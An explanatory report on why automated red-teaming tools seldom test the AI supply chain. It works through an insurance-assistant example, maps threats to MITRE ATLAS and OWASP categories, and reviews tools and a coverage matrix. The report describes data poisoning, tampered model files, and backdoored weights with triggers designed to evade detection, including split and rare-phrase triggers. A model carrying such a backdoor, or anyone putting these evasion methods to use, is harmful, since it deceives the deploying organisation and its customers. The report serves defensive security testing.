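# Why automated red-teaming rarely tests the AI supply chain, and what would be needed

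## The AI supply chain and how automated red-teaming works

An organisation that deploys an AI system usually builds very little of it. The model comes from another company, the training examples from a public collection, and most of the software from outside vendors and volunteers. The AI supply chain is everything used to build and deliver such a system: data, software packages, automated build and publishing jobs, model files, and the sites that host them. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with one of these inputs so that the harm arrives through a source the victim trusts.

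Automated red-teaming uses software to generate attacks on an AI system, run them and score the results. In most of these tools, the attack is a prompt and the target is the finished system.

### A running example

Suppose an insurance company wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about their claims. An engineer goes to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face that hosts models and datasets, and downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are free to download. She fine-tunes it by continuing its training on a smaller, public dataset of customer-service conversations. She then puts an open-source gateway package in front of the model. The gateway receives each customer's request, passes it to the model, keeps the logs and stores the access keys.

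A build pipeline, a chain of automated jobs, then tests the code, packs the gateway and the model into a container image (a bundle of software with everything it needs to run) and publishes the image to the company's servers.

None of this is unusual. Fine-tuning is the most common way organisations use open-source models, according to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

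### Where an outsider could tamper

Anyone who can contribute to a public dataset used for training can add examples that teach the model something the company does not want, an attack called data poisoning. Private data is also vulnerable because companies often hire outside firms to label it, and MITRE notes that an attacker can change the labels at those firms.

The gateway is a package that depends on other packages, which have dependencies of their own. An attacker can take over a legitimate package, publish a malicious one under a similar name, or register a package name that language models tend to invent when programmers ask them for code. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes a slower method, in which the attacker publishes a harmless component, waits until enough people rely on it, and then pushes a malicious update. Teams look hardest at a component when they first consider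 adopting it, so they check the update less carefully than the original.

An intruder in the build pipeline can add code after the last human review. The intruder may not need to enter the pipeline. If the company keeps its container images in a registry, someone with write access to the registry can overwrite an image under its existing name, and the automated jobs will fetch the replacement.

Besides weights, a model file can contain configuration, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), a template that arranges the conversation, and sometimes program code. Some file formats can run code when the file is loaded. Even without such code, a doctored template can insert hidden instructions into every conversation.

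An attacker can also alter the weights themselves, by retraining a good model so that it behaves normally except when a particular phrase appears, and then uploading the result. The file contains no malicious program, only different numbers. To exploit the model, the attacker still has to get the phrase to it, an instance of what MITRE calls secondary access. This is easy with a public-facing insurance assistant, because any customer can send it messages.

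An attacker who takes over the hub account can reach several of the other points at once. Anyone who steals the model publisher's password or access token can upload a new version under the publisher's name, with changed weights, a changed template or added code, and the company's engineer still sees the same trusted page.

MITRE's list of supply-chain targets also includes hardware and the tools that AI agents call. The example covers neither, because the insurance assistant is a plain question-answering system that runs on rented machines.

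### The red-teaming loop

Before launch, the company runs an automated red-teaming tool against the assistant. The tool has a goal, such as making the assistant reveal another customer's claim, and works towards it in a loop.

1. Generate an input. The tool takes an attack prompt from a stored collection, fills in a template, or asks a second language model to write one.
2. Send it to the assistant and record the reply.
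3. Apply a success check, the rule that decides whether the attack worked. The simplest check looks for a fixed string, such as a fake claim number that the testers planted beforehand. Other tools use a trained classifier, or a language model with written grading instructions.
4. Vary the input. The tool rewords the prompt, translates it, disguises it in some encoding or continues the conversation, often starting from whatever came closest last time, and sends it again until it succeeds or runs out of budget.
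5. Report an attack success rate.

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted, so it depends heavily on what counts as one attack. If a test makes 10 tries at each of 50 goals and 15 of the 500 tries succeed, the rate per try is 3%. The rate per goal could be anywhere from 4%, if the successes all fall on two goals, to 30%, if they fall on 15 different goals. More tries also raise the chance of at least one success. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 3%, that is about 26% for ten tries and 95% for a hundred. Real tries are not independent, because step 4 uses earlier failures to guide later tries, so the formula gives only a rough idea of what an attacker gains by persisting.

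The success check also makes errors. If it wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successes, 500 tries against a perfectly safe assistant would still produce about ten reported successes, enough to account for most of the fifteen above. Readers of a published attack success rate therefore need to know the unit, the number of tries and the check's error rate.

The loop needs only enough access to send inputs and read replies. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can reach, and two of its categories together describe the loop's access. A "black-box prompt user" can send prompts and observe outputs, and an "adaptive query adversary" can send many prompts and improve them from the responses. Some tools also act as the survey's "external-content adversary" by planting text in web pages or documents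 that the assistant will later read.

The same scheme has separate categories for attackers who can influence training data, those who can supply fine-tuning data or model updates, and those who can tamper with model files, tokenizers and packages. Nearly all the tampering points listed earlier fall into these categories. Some red-teaming methods read the model's weights to compute more effective prompts, but they don't change the weights and still send only prompts.

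### Simulation, scanning and verification

Testing a supply chain takes other methods, and it helps to keep three words apart.

Attack simulation means running a harmless version of an attack to see whether the defences block or detect it. The insurance company could put a new version of one of the gateway's dependencies on a test package server, identical to the old one except for a line that sends the security team a message when it runs. If the pipeline installs the update and the message arrives, the defences failed to block the attack. They also failed to detect it if the staff on duty, who do not know about the exercise, raise no alarm.

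Scanning means inspecting an item for signs of tampering, without attacking anything. The engineer runs a program that checks the downloaded model file for instructions that would execute when the file is loaded. A scanner can miss tampering that its rules don't cover, and it can flag clean files.

Verification means checking that an item is the one its stated producer released and that it was made in the stated way. Here the engineer checks the digital signature on the model file. Only the holder of the producer's secret key could have made this signature, and it no longer matches if a single byte of the file changes. A valid signature rules out a swap between the producer and the company, but the producer could still have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data before signing it.

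These tests cannot replace one another. A clean scan of today's model file does not show how the pipeline would handle a malicious package next month, and a pipeline that blocks the fake update in the exercise may still be serving a model that somebody altered last year. Automated red-teaming is closest to simulation because it also carries out attacks, but it does so from the customer's end of the system.

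Natanzi and Tang tabulate typical defences for each stage in the life of a language model. For packaging and supply chain, they list signed artifacts and reproducible builds (building the same source again and comparing the output) for verification, along with dependency scanning. They also list sandboxed loaders, which limit the damage a bad file can do, and documentation in the form of model cards and software bills of materials. They don't list attack simulation for this stage, and they place red-teaming under alignment training. They present the table as a checklist rather than a complete catalogue, so the omission is weak evidence by itself, but it fits a division of labour in which people test models by attacking them and check packages by inspecting them.

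### The ATLAS and OWASP categories

Two public lists give these threats standard names, and test reports often cite them by number.

ATLAS comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) explains that ATLAS arranges attacks by tactics, which are the attacker's goals, and techniques, which are the methods. Each technique has a number beginning with AML.T, and many have sub-techniques, which are numbered after a further point. MITRE also rates each technique's maturity as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, in rising order.

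The July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS includes AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010), which has six sub-techniques: hardware, AI software, data, model, container registry and AI agent tool. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) maps its guidance on AI supply chains to this entry. Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) is a separate entry. Poisoning has two main entries, Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) for the data and Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) for the model.

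The second list is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer community best known for its ranking of web-application risks. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August. Its categories are broad, much coarser than those in ATLAS. Supply Chain is now LLM04:2026 and Data and Model Poisoning is LLM05:2026, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide by the security vendor Invicti. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* give the same order. Unsafe artifacts have no entry of their own, but Invicti places "artifact-trust failure" under Supply Chain.

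The tampering points in the example correspond to the two lists roughly as follows.

| Tampering point | Closest ATLAS entry, July 2026 | MITRE's maturity rating | Closest OWASP entry, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Realized | LLM05 |
| Gateway's dependencies | AML.T0010.001 AI Software | Realized | LLM04 |
| Build pipeline | AML.T0010.004 Container Registry | Demonstrated | LLM04 |
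| Model file | AML.T0011.000 Unsafe AI Artifacts | Realized | LLM04 |
| Weights | AML.T0018.000 Poison AI Model | Demonstrated | LLM05 |
| Hub account | AML.T0012 Valid Accounts | Realized | LLM04 |

The build pipeline fits least well. MITRE limits AML.T0010 to the "unique portions" of the AI supply chain, and build machinery is common to all software, so the container registry is only the nearest match. The two OWASP entries also overlap, since a poisoned model from a hub belongs under both. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, from the previous edition, already acknowledged an overlap with the poisoning entry.

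LLM04 was Data and Model Poisoning in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list but is Supply Chain in the 2026 edition. Anyone comparing test reports therefore needs to know which edition each one uses, because "LLM04" without a year could refer to either category.

ATLAS has the same problem, though it is less visible. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced a move to monthly releases in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, and entries change in meaning as well as in name. When Kiribuchi and colleagues mapped attacks to ATLAS in 2025, AML.T0018.001 meant injecting a malicious payload into a model. It now means modifying a model's architecture, and embedded malware is AML.T0018.002. The scope of entries has also widened. An older version of MITRE's *Unsafe AI Artifacts* covered code that runs when someone opens a stored model. The July 2026 version adds chat templates,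 tokenizer metadata and configuration, and includes attacks that don't exploit a software vulnerability. A tool that fully covered the old version may cover only part of the current one.

OWASP's rankings are poor evidence of how often each kind of attack happens. "Supply Chain" and "Data and Model Poisoning" each dropped one place in 2026, but only because "Excessive Agency", the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth to third. Invicti reports that the ranking is based three-quarters on a vote of practitioners and one-quarter on a count of incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. On the incident count alone, prompt injection (getting a model to treat an attacker's text as instructions) would have fallen out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to good defences and kept it first. That may be right, but the incidents come from public vulnerability databases,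 which record product flaws more readily than poisoned datasets or successful prompt injections.

Security teams use the OWASP list as a coverage checklist for red-teaming, according to Real Python. The loop described above can test much of the list's first entry, prompt injection, but much less of the fourth and fifth. MITRE has begun to supplement its ATLAS catalogue with scripted playbooks that teams can run to imitate attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter name only one initial scenario, prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

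## What existing red-teaming tools cover

MITRE's choice of prompt injection for its first playbook is typical of the field. Several groups have counted what red-teaming tools and benchmarks test, and their counts suggest that few test the supply chain. But each count has weaknesses, and the tools' documentation describes some checks that the counts miss.

### Published counts

The most detailed review is *AI security testing*, from the OWASP AI Exchange, a project that publishes guidance on AI security. It covers ten open-source tools, five for predictive AI (systems that classify or score their inputs, such as fraud detectors) and five for generative AI. Each tool has a table of 15 threats, with a tick beside the ones it covers. No tool has a tick for training-data poisoning. Three of the predictive tools (ART, Armory and TextAttack) have one for "development time model poisoning", which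 means tampering with a model before its developers release it, but none of the generative tools (PyRIT, garak, Prompt Fuzzer, Guardrail and Promptfoo) does.

These blanks are weak evidence that the tools lack tests for those threats. The ten tables have 150 boxes and only 21 ticks, ten of which are for evasion, meaning inputs crafted to mislead a model. Nine of the 15 threats have no tick for any tool. One of the nine is data disclosure, although Promptfoo now has a set of tests for leaks of personal data. The reviewers relied on public repositories, documentation and community discussions, and they date their assessment to September 2024, so some blanks may be out of date. The categories also overlap. The same page defines model poisoning to include manipulation of the training data, so a tool with a tick for model poisoning may also cover poisoned data.

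In *BLACKICE*, Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald (2025), from the AI red team at Databricks, a data and AI company, present a container image with 14 open-source tools ready to run. They chose the tools by reading red-teaming guidelines, AI developers' reports on their own testing and the results of red-teaming competitions, and by talking to practitioners. Only one of the 14, Fickling, scans model files. It looks for malicious code in files stored in Python's pickle format, which can run code when someone loads them.

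Because of that one scanner, the paper maps BlackIce to AML.T0010, the ATLAS entry for AI Supply Chain Compromise, and includes supply-chain integrity among the areas with "comprehensive coverage". But a pickle scanner covers only part of one of the entry's six sub-techniques, the one for tampered models. Another tool in the bundle, EasyEdit, changes the knowledge stored in a model. A tester could use it to alter a model harmlessly and see whether the company's checks detect the change, but the paper doesn't describe that use.

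The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined 23 resources that it found through contacts in the red-teaming community. Eighteen can run tests against a model directly, and the other five only assist testers, for example by generating prompts. CSET gives no count for the supply chain, but its main argument is that a tool's design builds in a threat model, a set of assumptions about who attacks, by what route and with what effect. This helps explain the low numbers elsewhere.

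CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to test its vault. If the bank gives them lockpicks, it learns about its locks, and if it gives them personnel files, it learns whether a caller can talk the staff into opening the door. Similarly, a tool that sends prompts to a finished model simulates an attacker who does the same. The insurance company could send more prompts and still not learn whether its pipeline would install a malicious package.

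The largest audit concerns benchmarks, the fixed sets of attacks that researchers use to compare models. For *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the attacks mentioned in 932 research papers, then merged the duplicates into 2,521 groups. They arranged the kinds of attack in a grid, with four rows for the attacker's aims (harmful output, control of the system's tools, stolen information and disrupted service) and six columns for the defences that an attack gets around. They then used the documentation of public benchmarks to mark which cells each one tests. The three main benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover at most six of the 24 cells (25%), and three more benchmarks add none.

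The grid does not include attacks on training. The extraction also found 414 types of these, but Iyer and colleagues excluded them because they require a different threat model and other surveys already cover them. That is a reasonable limit for one study, but it means the 25% covers only attacks made through the input of a deployed model. The 414 may also be an undercount, since the language model was instructed to reject training-phase techniques during the extraction.

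*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) lists five benchmarks that researchers use in red-teaming exercises, including HarmBench and JailBench. All five test how a model responds to prompts.

### What garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo and ART run

Developers often compare scanners by the number of attacks they contain. Augustus, a scanner for security professionals, comes with a table that lists more than 210 types of probe for Augustus, more than 160 for garak and 119 plugins for Promptfoo, which now lists 157. These totals are a poor measure of supply chain coverage, because adding fifty jailbreaks raises the total without testing any more of the company's packages. To judge that coverage, a tester has to look at what each check runs.

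Most of the attacks in garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, are prompts. For instance, NVIDIA lists a prompt begging the model for a Windows product key. Agent Breaker, a more elaborate attack, uses a second model to look for weaknesses in an AI agent's tools and then exploits them through conversation.

One garak probe, HF_Files, checks a Hugging Face model's files for pickles and executable programs. It is off by default and works with only three kinds of target. Its detectors identify a file's format from its name or content, so a pickle hit shows only that the model includes a pickle, as many harmless models do. The probe does not determine what the pickle would do, and it would not detect a doctored chat template.

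HF_Files's tag, owasp:llm05, could also mislead readers because it gives no year. The tag probably dates from the first edition of OWASP's list, where the fifth entry was supply-chain vulnerabilities. The fifth entry is Improper Output Handling in the 2025 list and Data and Model Poisoning in the 2026 list, and neither describes a file listing. Anyone who checks the tag against the current list would think garak had tested for poisoning, when it had only looked for certain types of file.

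PyRIT, from Microsoft, is a framework for building red-teaming tests. Kaplan and colleagues describe its main parts as prompt targets, converters, executors and scorers. In the red-teaming loop, these respectively supply the system under attack, vary the prompts, run the sequence and evaluate the replies. None of them is a file scanner or a poisoning module. This is consistent with the OWASP review, which lists PyRIT as covering only evasion and direct prompt injection. A programmer could extend PyRIT to test the supply chain, but would have to write the test herself.

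Promptfoo covers more. Its catalogue, *Red Team Plugins*, lists three attacks with "poisoning" in their names. One tests documents that an assistant retrieves while answering, another tests an agent's memory, and the third tests whether a coding agent makes unsafe changes to a project's automated jobs. None of the plugins tampers with training data. Promptfoo's "redteam poison" command also produces tampered documents for retrieval, which the tester adds to the assistant's knowledge base to see whether its answers change. This does simulate an attack, but through documents that the finished system reads, whereas a poisoned training example would already have changed the model itself.

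Promptfoo also has a preset for Data and Model Poisoning, labelled owasp:llm:04. According to Promptfoo's guide to the OWASP list, the preset sends prompts that try to draw out harmful content, invented facts and agreement with a user's false assumptions. The guide says that Promptfoo can't directly prevent poisoning but can help detect its effects. These prompts could catch a model that poisoning has made worse in general, but they would miss a backdoor unless one of them contained the trigger. The preset's number follows the 2025 list. Someone using the 2026 numbering could read "passed LLM04" in a test report as meaning that the whole supply chain had been checked and found safe, when the test had only put a few hundred questions to a chatbot.

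Promptfoo's *LLM Supply Chain Security* recommends scanning model files with ModelAudit, a separate program, and comparing the behaviour of two versions of a model, such as the original and the fine-tuned one. For the comparison, the tester sends both versions the same attack prompts and compares their failure rates. The comparison is a sensible way to catch a provider's unannounced update, or fine-tuning that has weakened a model's safety training.

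The comparison is much less sensitive to a backdoor. In Promptfoo's sample settings, the check fails if the failure rate rises by more than 5%. If one of 500 prompts happened to contain the trigger, the failure rate would rise by 0.2 percentage points, too little to fail the check, assuming the limit means five percentage points. The comparison will also show no change if the attacker altered the model before the company first measured it.

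The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that began at IBM, comes closest to simulating poisoning. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, it simulates attacks during development. Its listed tasks are classification, object detection and speech recognition, so a team with a text-generating assistant would probably have to adapt it. The team would also need to be able to retrain the model. BlackIce includes ART, but poisoning is not among the six capabilities that Kaplan and colleagues list for the bundle.

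### Scanners outside the red-teaming tools

Scanning is much better supplied than these counts suggest, because most supply-chain scanners are separate products that surveys of red-teaming tools leave out.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a check on the model hub that shows visitors the outside code each pickle calls. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes how Fickling can block a pickle from loading if it calls anything outside an approved list. Promptfoo's ModelAudit reads at least 42 file formats, by the company's count. Promptfoo's *Model Scanning* says the tool searches for dangerous pickles, embedded programs and encoded payloads, and its *ModelAudit Scanners* lists a check on the distribution of the weights.

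Commercial suppliers offer similar checks. JFrog's *Scan Your ML Models* describes a scanner, still in beta, for code that would run when a model loads. JFrog's platform does not store the results of on-demand scans, which appear on the user's machine, so a team that wants evidence for a later audit has to save them. Socket has an experimental service for Hugging Face that scans model files and the packages and code published with them, which makes it one of the few products here to cover two of the insurance company's tampering points.

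There is less evidence about how well the scanners work. In *ModelAudit vs ModelScan*, Webster compared ModelAudit with a rival scanner from Protect AI on 11 files. Webster co-founded Promptfoo, which makes ModelAudit. The test set-up is public, so others can repeat it, but with so few files, a single mistake changes the result by about nine percentage points.

All these products inspect only the items passed to them, and it is easy to set up a pipeline that fails to pass them a malicious one. For example, Promptfoo's guide includes a sample job that runs ModelAudit whenever a file changes in the "models" folder of a code repository. If the insurance company's pipeline downloads its model straight from the hub while building the container image, nothing in that folder changes, so the scan never starts and the company deploys the model unscanned. Sending a harmless but suspicious-looking file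 along the same route would immediately expose the mistake.

For AI agents, the OWASP AI Exchange suggests tests of this kind, such as substituting a different model or tampering with a tool, but it does not name a program that runs them. Its advice for systems that retrieve documents is more concrete. The tester puts a test payload in a document, sends the document through the real intake process, confirms that the system retrieves it, and only then checks whether the model acts on the payload. If the attack fails, the tester knows at which step it failed. The same procedure would work for a software package or a training example, but none of the four tools above includes a ready-made version for either.

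### Building a coverage matrix

A coverage matrix is a table that shows which threats a company has tested and which kinds of test it used. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to set minimum coverage before they begin and to report untested threats as findings. A matrix makes the untested threats easy to see.

The rows come from the company's own inputs, with one row for each way of tampering. A row is too broad if a test can fill it without examining most of what it covers, as happened when BlackIce's pickle scanner counted as covering all of AML.T0010. Splitting rows that are too broad turns the six tampering points in the insurance example into eight rows. Adding code to the build pipeline and overwriting an image in the container registry need separate rows because different defences stop them. The same is true of code that runs when a model file loads and a doctored chat template.

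The columns are simulate, scan and verify. A behavioural comparison uses attack prompts, but it belongs under "scan" because the tester is inspecting a model for signs of tampering and has not tampered with anything.

It helps to write down what each cell should establish before looking at any tools, because a team that starts from its tools will tend to write rows that those tools can fill. For the gateway's dependencies, the simulation is the fake update described earlier, the scan looks for malicious code in the installed packages, and verification confirms that each package came from its stated publisher.

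The entries should come from records of tests the team has run. A product's feature list is not enough, because a feature may be off by default, as garak's file check is. A useful entry gives the tool and its version, the date, the exact item tested and any known error rate. The team should also have tried each scanner on at least one item it should flag and one it should pass. Otherwise, a clean result might only mean that the scanner can't read the file.

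Suppose the insurance company has run four tests before launch. It sent the same attack prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning. It checked that ModelAudit flagged a harmless pickle built to start a program and passed a clean one, but nobody tried a doctored template. It then used ModelAudit to scan the downloaded model file. The company compared the gateway's packages with a list of known malicious ones, and the engineer checked the publisher's signature on the downloaded model. The matrix then looks like this.

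| Threat | Simulate | Scan | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples in the public dataset | None | Partial: prompts before and after fine-tuning | None |
| Malicious update to a gateway dependency | None | Partial: known malicious packages only | None |
| Code added in the build pipeline | None | None | None |
| Image overwritten in the container registry | None | None | None |
| Code that runs when the model file loads | None | Done: ModelAudit | Partial: signature |
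| Doctored chat template | None | Unproven: no trial with a bad template | Partial: signature |
| Backdoor in the downloaded weights | None | Partial: ModelAudit's weight check | Partial: signature |
| New version uploaded from a stolen hub account | None | None | Partial: signature |

The signature entries are partial because an attacker could have altered the file before the publisher signed it, and someone who stole the publisher's hub account may also have stolen the signing key. The prompt comparison is in the row for datasets but not the row for downloaded weights. For downloaded weights, the baseline is the downloaded model itself, so any backdoor already in it would be on both sides of the comparison.

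Fifteen of the 24 cells are marked "None", including the whole simulation column, and only one is marked "Done". The company could correctly report its coverage as 4% if it counts only that cell, 33% if it adds the seven partial ones, or 75% if it counts every row with at least a partial test. In Iyer and colleagues' audit, benchmark coverage likewise rises from 25% to about 80% if each cell is weighted by the number of attack types in it, because the benchmarks cover the cells that researchers have studied most. A coverage percentage is therefore of little use without the matrix behind it.

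The matrix can also hide gaps between stages. The engineer checked the signature when she downloaded the model, but fine-tuning then changed the weights, so the publisher's signature no longer matches the deployed model. Someone could alter the model between fine-tuning and packaging without changing any entry in the matrix. To find such gaps, testers also have to record in each entry where in the pipeline the test ran, and run at least some tests that follow a single tampered item from its source to the running assistant.

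## Why testing inputs and outputs does not reach the supply chain

The simulation column in the insurance company's matrix is empty, and most red-teaming tools offer little to fill it. The likely causes are limited access, success checks that apply only to replies, the cost of retraining, the law, divided responsibility, and the priorities of researchers and buyers. There is evidence that most of these conditions exist, but their role in causing the gap is an inference.

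### Access and success checks

Limited access is the best-documented cause. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the ability to fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, source code, documentation and results of internal tests. An auditor needs outside-the-box access to evaluate a dataset or use the source code, but the external audits of proprietary models known at the time had relied on black-box access and a few documents.

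*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it works with any kind of model, gives evidence about the actual system under audit, and carries less risk than deeper access. These are good reasons to start with black-box tests, but such tests don't help an auditor who needs to inspect a package.

Lack of access explains much less when companies test their own systems. The insurance company has the downloaded weights, the fine-tuning data and the build pipeline. It lacks only what stayed upstream, such as the data the publisher used to train the model.

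The way tools check whether an attack succeeded is a less certain cause. CSET found that over half of the evaluation tools in its survey use an AI system to score the target's responses. Suppose a malicious update to the gateway copies the company's access keys to a stranger's server. If the target's replies stay the same, the attack success rate won't change, however many prompts the tool sends. To detect the theft, a test would have to check something other than the replies, such as outgoing network connections.

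Tests of AI agents can cover more than inputs and outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that testers review an agent's tool calls, memory and messages as well as its final output. But the attackers it suggests modelling act through user messages, tool output or the agent's memory, so their attacks begin only after the agent has been built.

Because of how they work, these checks miss a compromise that leaves replies unchanged. This may have discouraged developers from adding supply-chain tests, but that is a fairly weak inference because a suitable check is easy to build. In the fake-update exercise described earlier, the planted line sends a message when it runs, and that message shows that the attack succeeded.

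### The odds of finding a trigger

A backdoor in the weights changes the model's replies only when the trigger is present. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) called red-teaming "a very hard exploration problem" because a prompt can be any combination of text.

Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the units of text it reads) and the trigger is three exact tokens in a row. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, possible triggers. A prompt of 102 tokens has 100 positions where a three-token sequence can start, so a million random prompts contain about 10^8 sequences. The chance that one of them is the trigger is 10^8 ÷ (1.25 × 10^14), or about 8 in 10 million. The tester would need about 870 billion prompts for an even chance of finding the trigger, which would take about 27 years at a thousand prompts per second.

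Counting every position is reasonable, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger's place in the prompt makes little difference. It also found that other words could set off the backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise reports that partial or corrupted triggers often work, and that in some models a single token from the trigger is enough. A test is therefore much more likely to set off such a backdoor than one that requires the exact trigger.

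| What sets off the backdoor | Chance that a million random prompts include it |
|---|---|
| Three exact tokens in a row | 8 in 10 million |
| Any two of the three, in their correct places | 11% |
| Any one of the three | Almost certain (about 6,000 of the prompts would contain one) |
| Two different three-token sequences in the same prompt | 6 in 10^19 |

A careful attacker can lower the odds again. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that spreads trigger tokens across different parts of the prompt and works only when all of them are present, as in the last row. Attackers can also train a model to ignore near-matches to the trigger, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises as a possible limit on trigger-finding methods.

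According to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), research has moved from odd-looking tokens towards triggers that blend into legitimate input. Random tokens rarely form a sensible phrase, so the tester should send ordinary text, and the chance that the trigger appears depends on how common the phrase is. In 100 million positions, a phrase that occurs once in ten million would appear about ten times, while one that occurs once in a hundred billion would have only a 0.1% chance of appearing. The attacker has good reason to choose a rare phrase, because customers would set off the backdoor by accident if the phrase were common. The test prompts also have to resemble the messages that customers send, and a collection of jailbreaks contains few ordinary customer questions, such as those about water damage.

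Some backdoors respond to a topic or a style of writing. Test prompts can easily hit a topic. If customers' questions fell into 1,000 equally common topics, a million prompts would cover each about 1,000 times. But the success check would have to detect, for example, that the assistant's advice on one kind of claim had become slightly worse.

Other backdoors cannot be triggered by a single prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one attack whose trigger is split across a conversation, and another in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. The second would be a particular problem for the insurance company, because prompting the model before fine-tuning could not reveal the backdoor.

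A tester who has the weights can narrow the search. *TokenScanner* (2026) presents a method that scores every token in the vocabulary to find triggers in add-ons to image-generating models. It works because fragments of the trigger, and tokens close to it, usually set off the backdoor too. With the vocabulary above, that means 50,000 candidates instead of 1.25 × 10^14. But having the weights does not guarantee success. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports drawing 512 free outputs from a backdoored model to look for the trigger. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

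The search problem is therefore a documented obstacle to prompt-only testing, and Casper and colleagues also conclude that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors. But the problem applies only to what a model has learned. A malicious package in the gateway needs no trigger in a prompt, so the difficulty of finding triggers does not explain why tools leave packages untested.

### Retraining costs and legal limits

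To simulate data poisoning, a tester adds harmless marked examples to the training data, trains the model and checks whether it has learned them. Cost presumably deters tool developers from offering this test, though this inference is much stronger for training a model from scratch than for fine-tuning. Training costs rise roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so fine-tuning a model on ten million tokens costs about a hundred-thousandth as much as training it from scratch on a trillion.

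Researchers already make test backdoors on a modest scale. Microsoft put them into models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and its tests included LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of changing all the weights. *TokenScanner* used 120 clean add-ons for each applicable attack setting, just as controls. One attack in that study directly edits the weights of an existing add-on. The insurance company could run a basic poisoning test with one extra fine-tuning run.

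The cost to a vendor may matter more than the cost to the company. A tool that sends prompts works with almost any system that accepts text, but a poisoning test has to fit each customer's training setup. That would give vendors a good commercial reason to leave out poisoning tests, although this too is an inference.

Researchers have documented legal risks for people who test AI services. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usage policies of leading model providers often give good-faith security researchers no protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to take legal action against such researchers or close their accounts if the researchers follow established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities.

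Neither source deals with package registries or model hubs, so it is an inference, though a plausible one, that the deterrent applies there. A tester who uploads a fake malicious package to a public registry may expose strangers who never agreed to take part, and could break the registry's terms or the law even if the package does no damage. Breaking into a model publisher's hub account raises the same problems.

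But this rules out only live tests on other people's systems. The insurance company can run its own package server and upload whatever it likes. Before a test, conventional security teams agree written rules of engagement with the host organisation that set the scope, limits and legal protections. The insurance company still can't find out whether the public registry would have caught the package, or whether the publisher would notice a stolen password.

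### Divided responsibility, research and procurement

The separation between AI red teams and conventional ones is well documented. Sinha and colleagues use an earlier review to compare 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers describes a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers do, but none reports scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. Some of this difference is expected, because AI red-teaming papers are by definition about attacking models. Published papers also don't fully reflect what companies do privately.

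Companies divided these responsibilities before the current tools existed. In *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* (2021), Gupta and Dasgupta observed that data scientists had well-defined duties for training and testing models, but infrastructure engineers shared responsibility for deployment, so a model's security might fall to cybersecurity staff. *SecMLOps* (2026) proposes spreading security duties across business managers, data scientists, data engineers and software engineers, and adding a role to coordinate security throughout.

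At the insurance company, one engineer chooses the model, a platform team runs the pipeline, and the red team receives the finished assistant. Each could reasonably assume that someone else had checked the model file. This division of work may lead companies to skip supply-chain tests. That is an inference, but it would be easy to check by asking each team for its records.

Research priorities can also leave out the supply chain. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that conference papers on red-teaming language models, taken together, do not address the right problems. It calls for realistic attackers and attention to whole systems, but it uses "system" to mean a model in its deployment context, where a company can, for instance, detect and ban malicious users. Researchers could follow this advice without ever testing the supply chain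 by tampering with a dataset.

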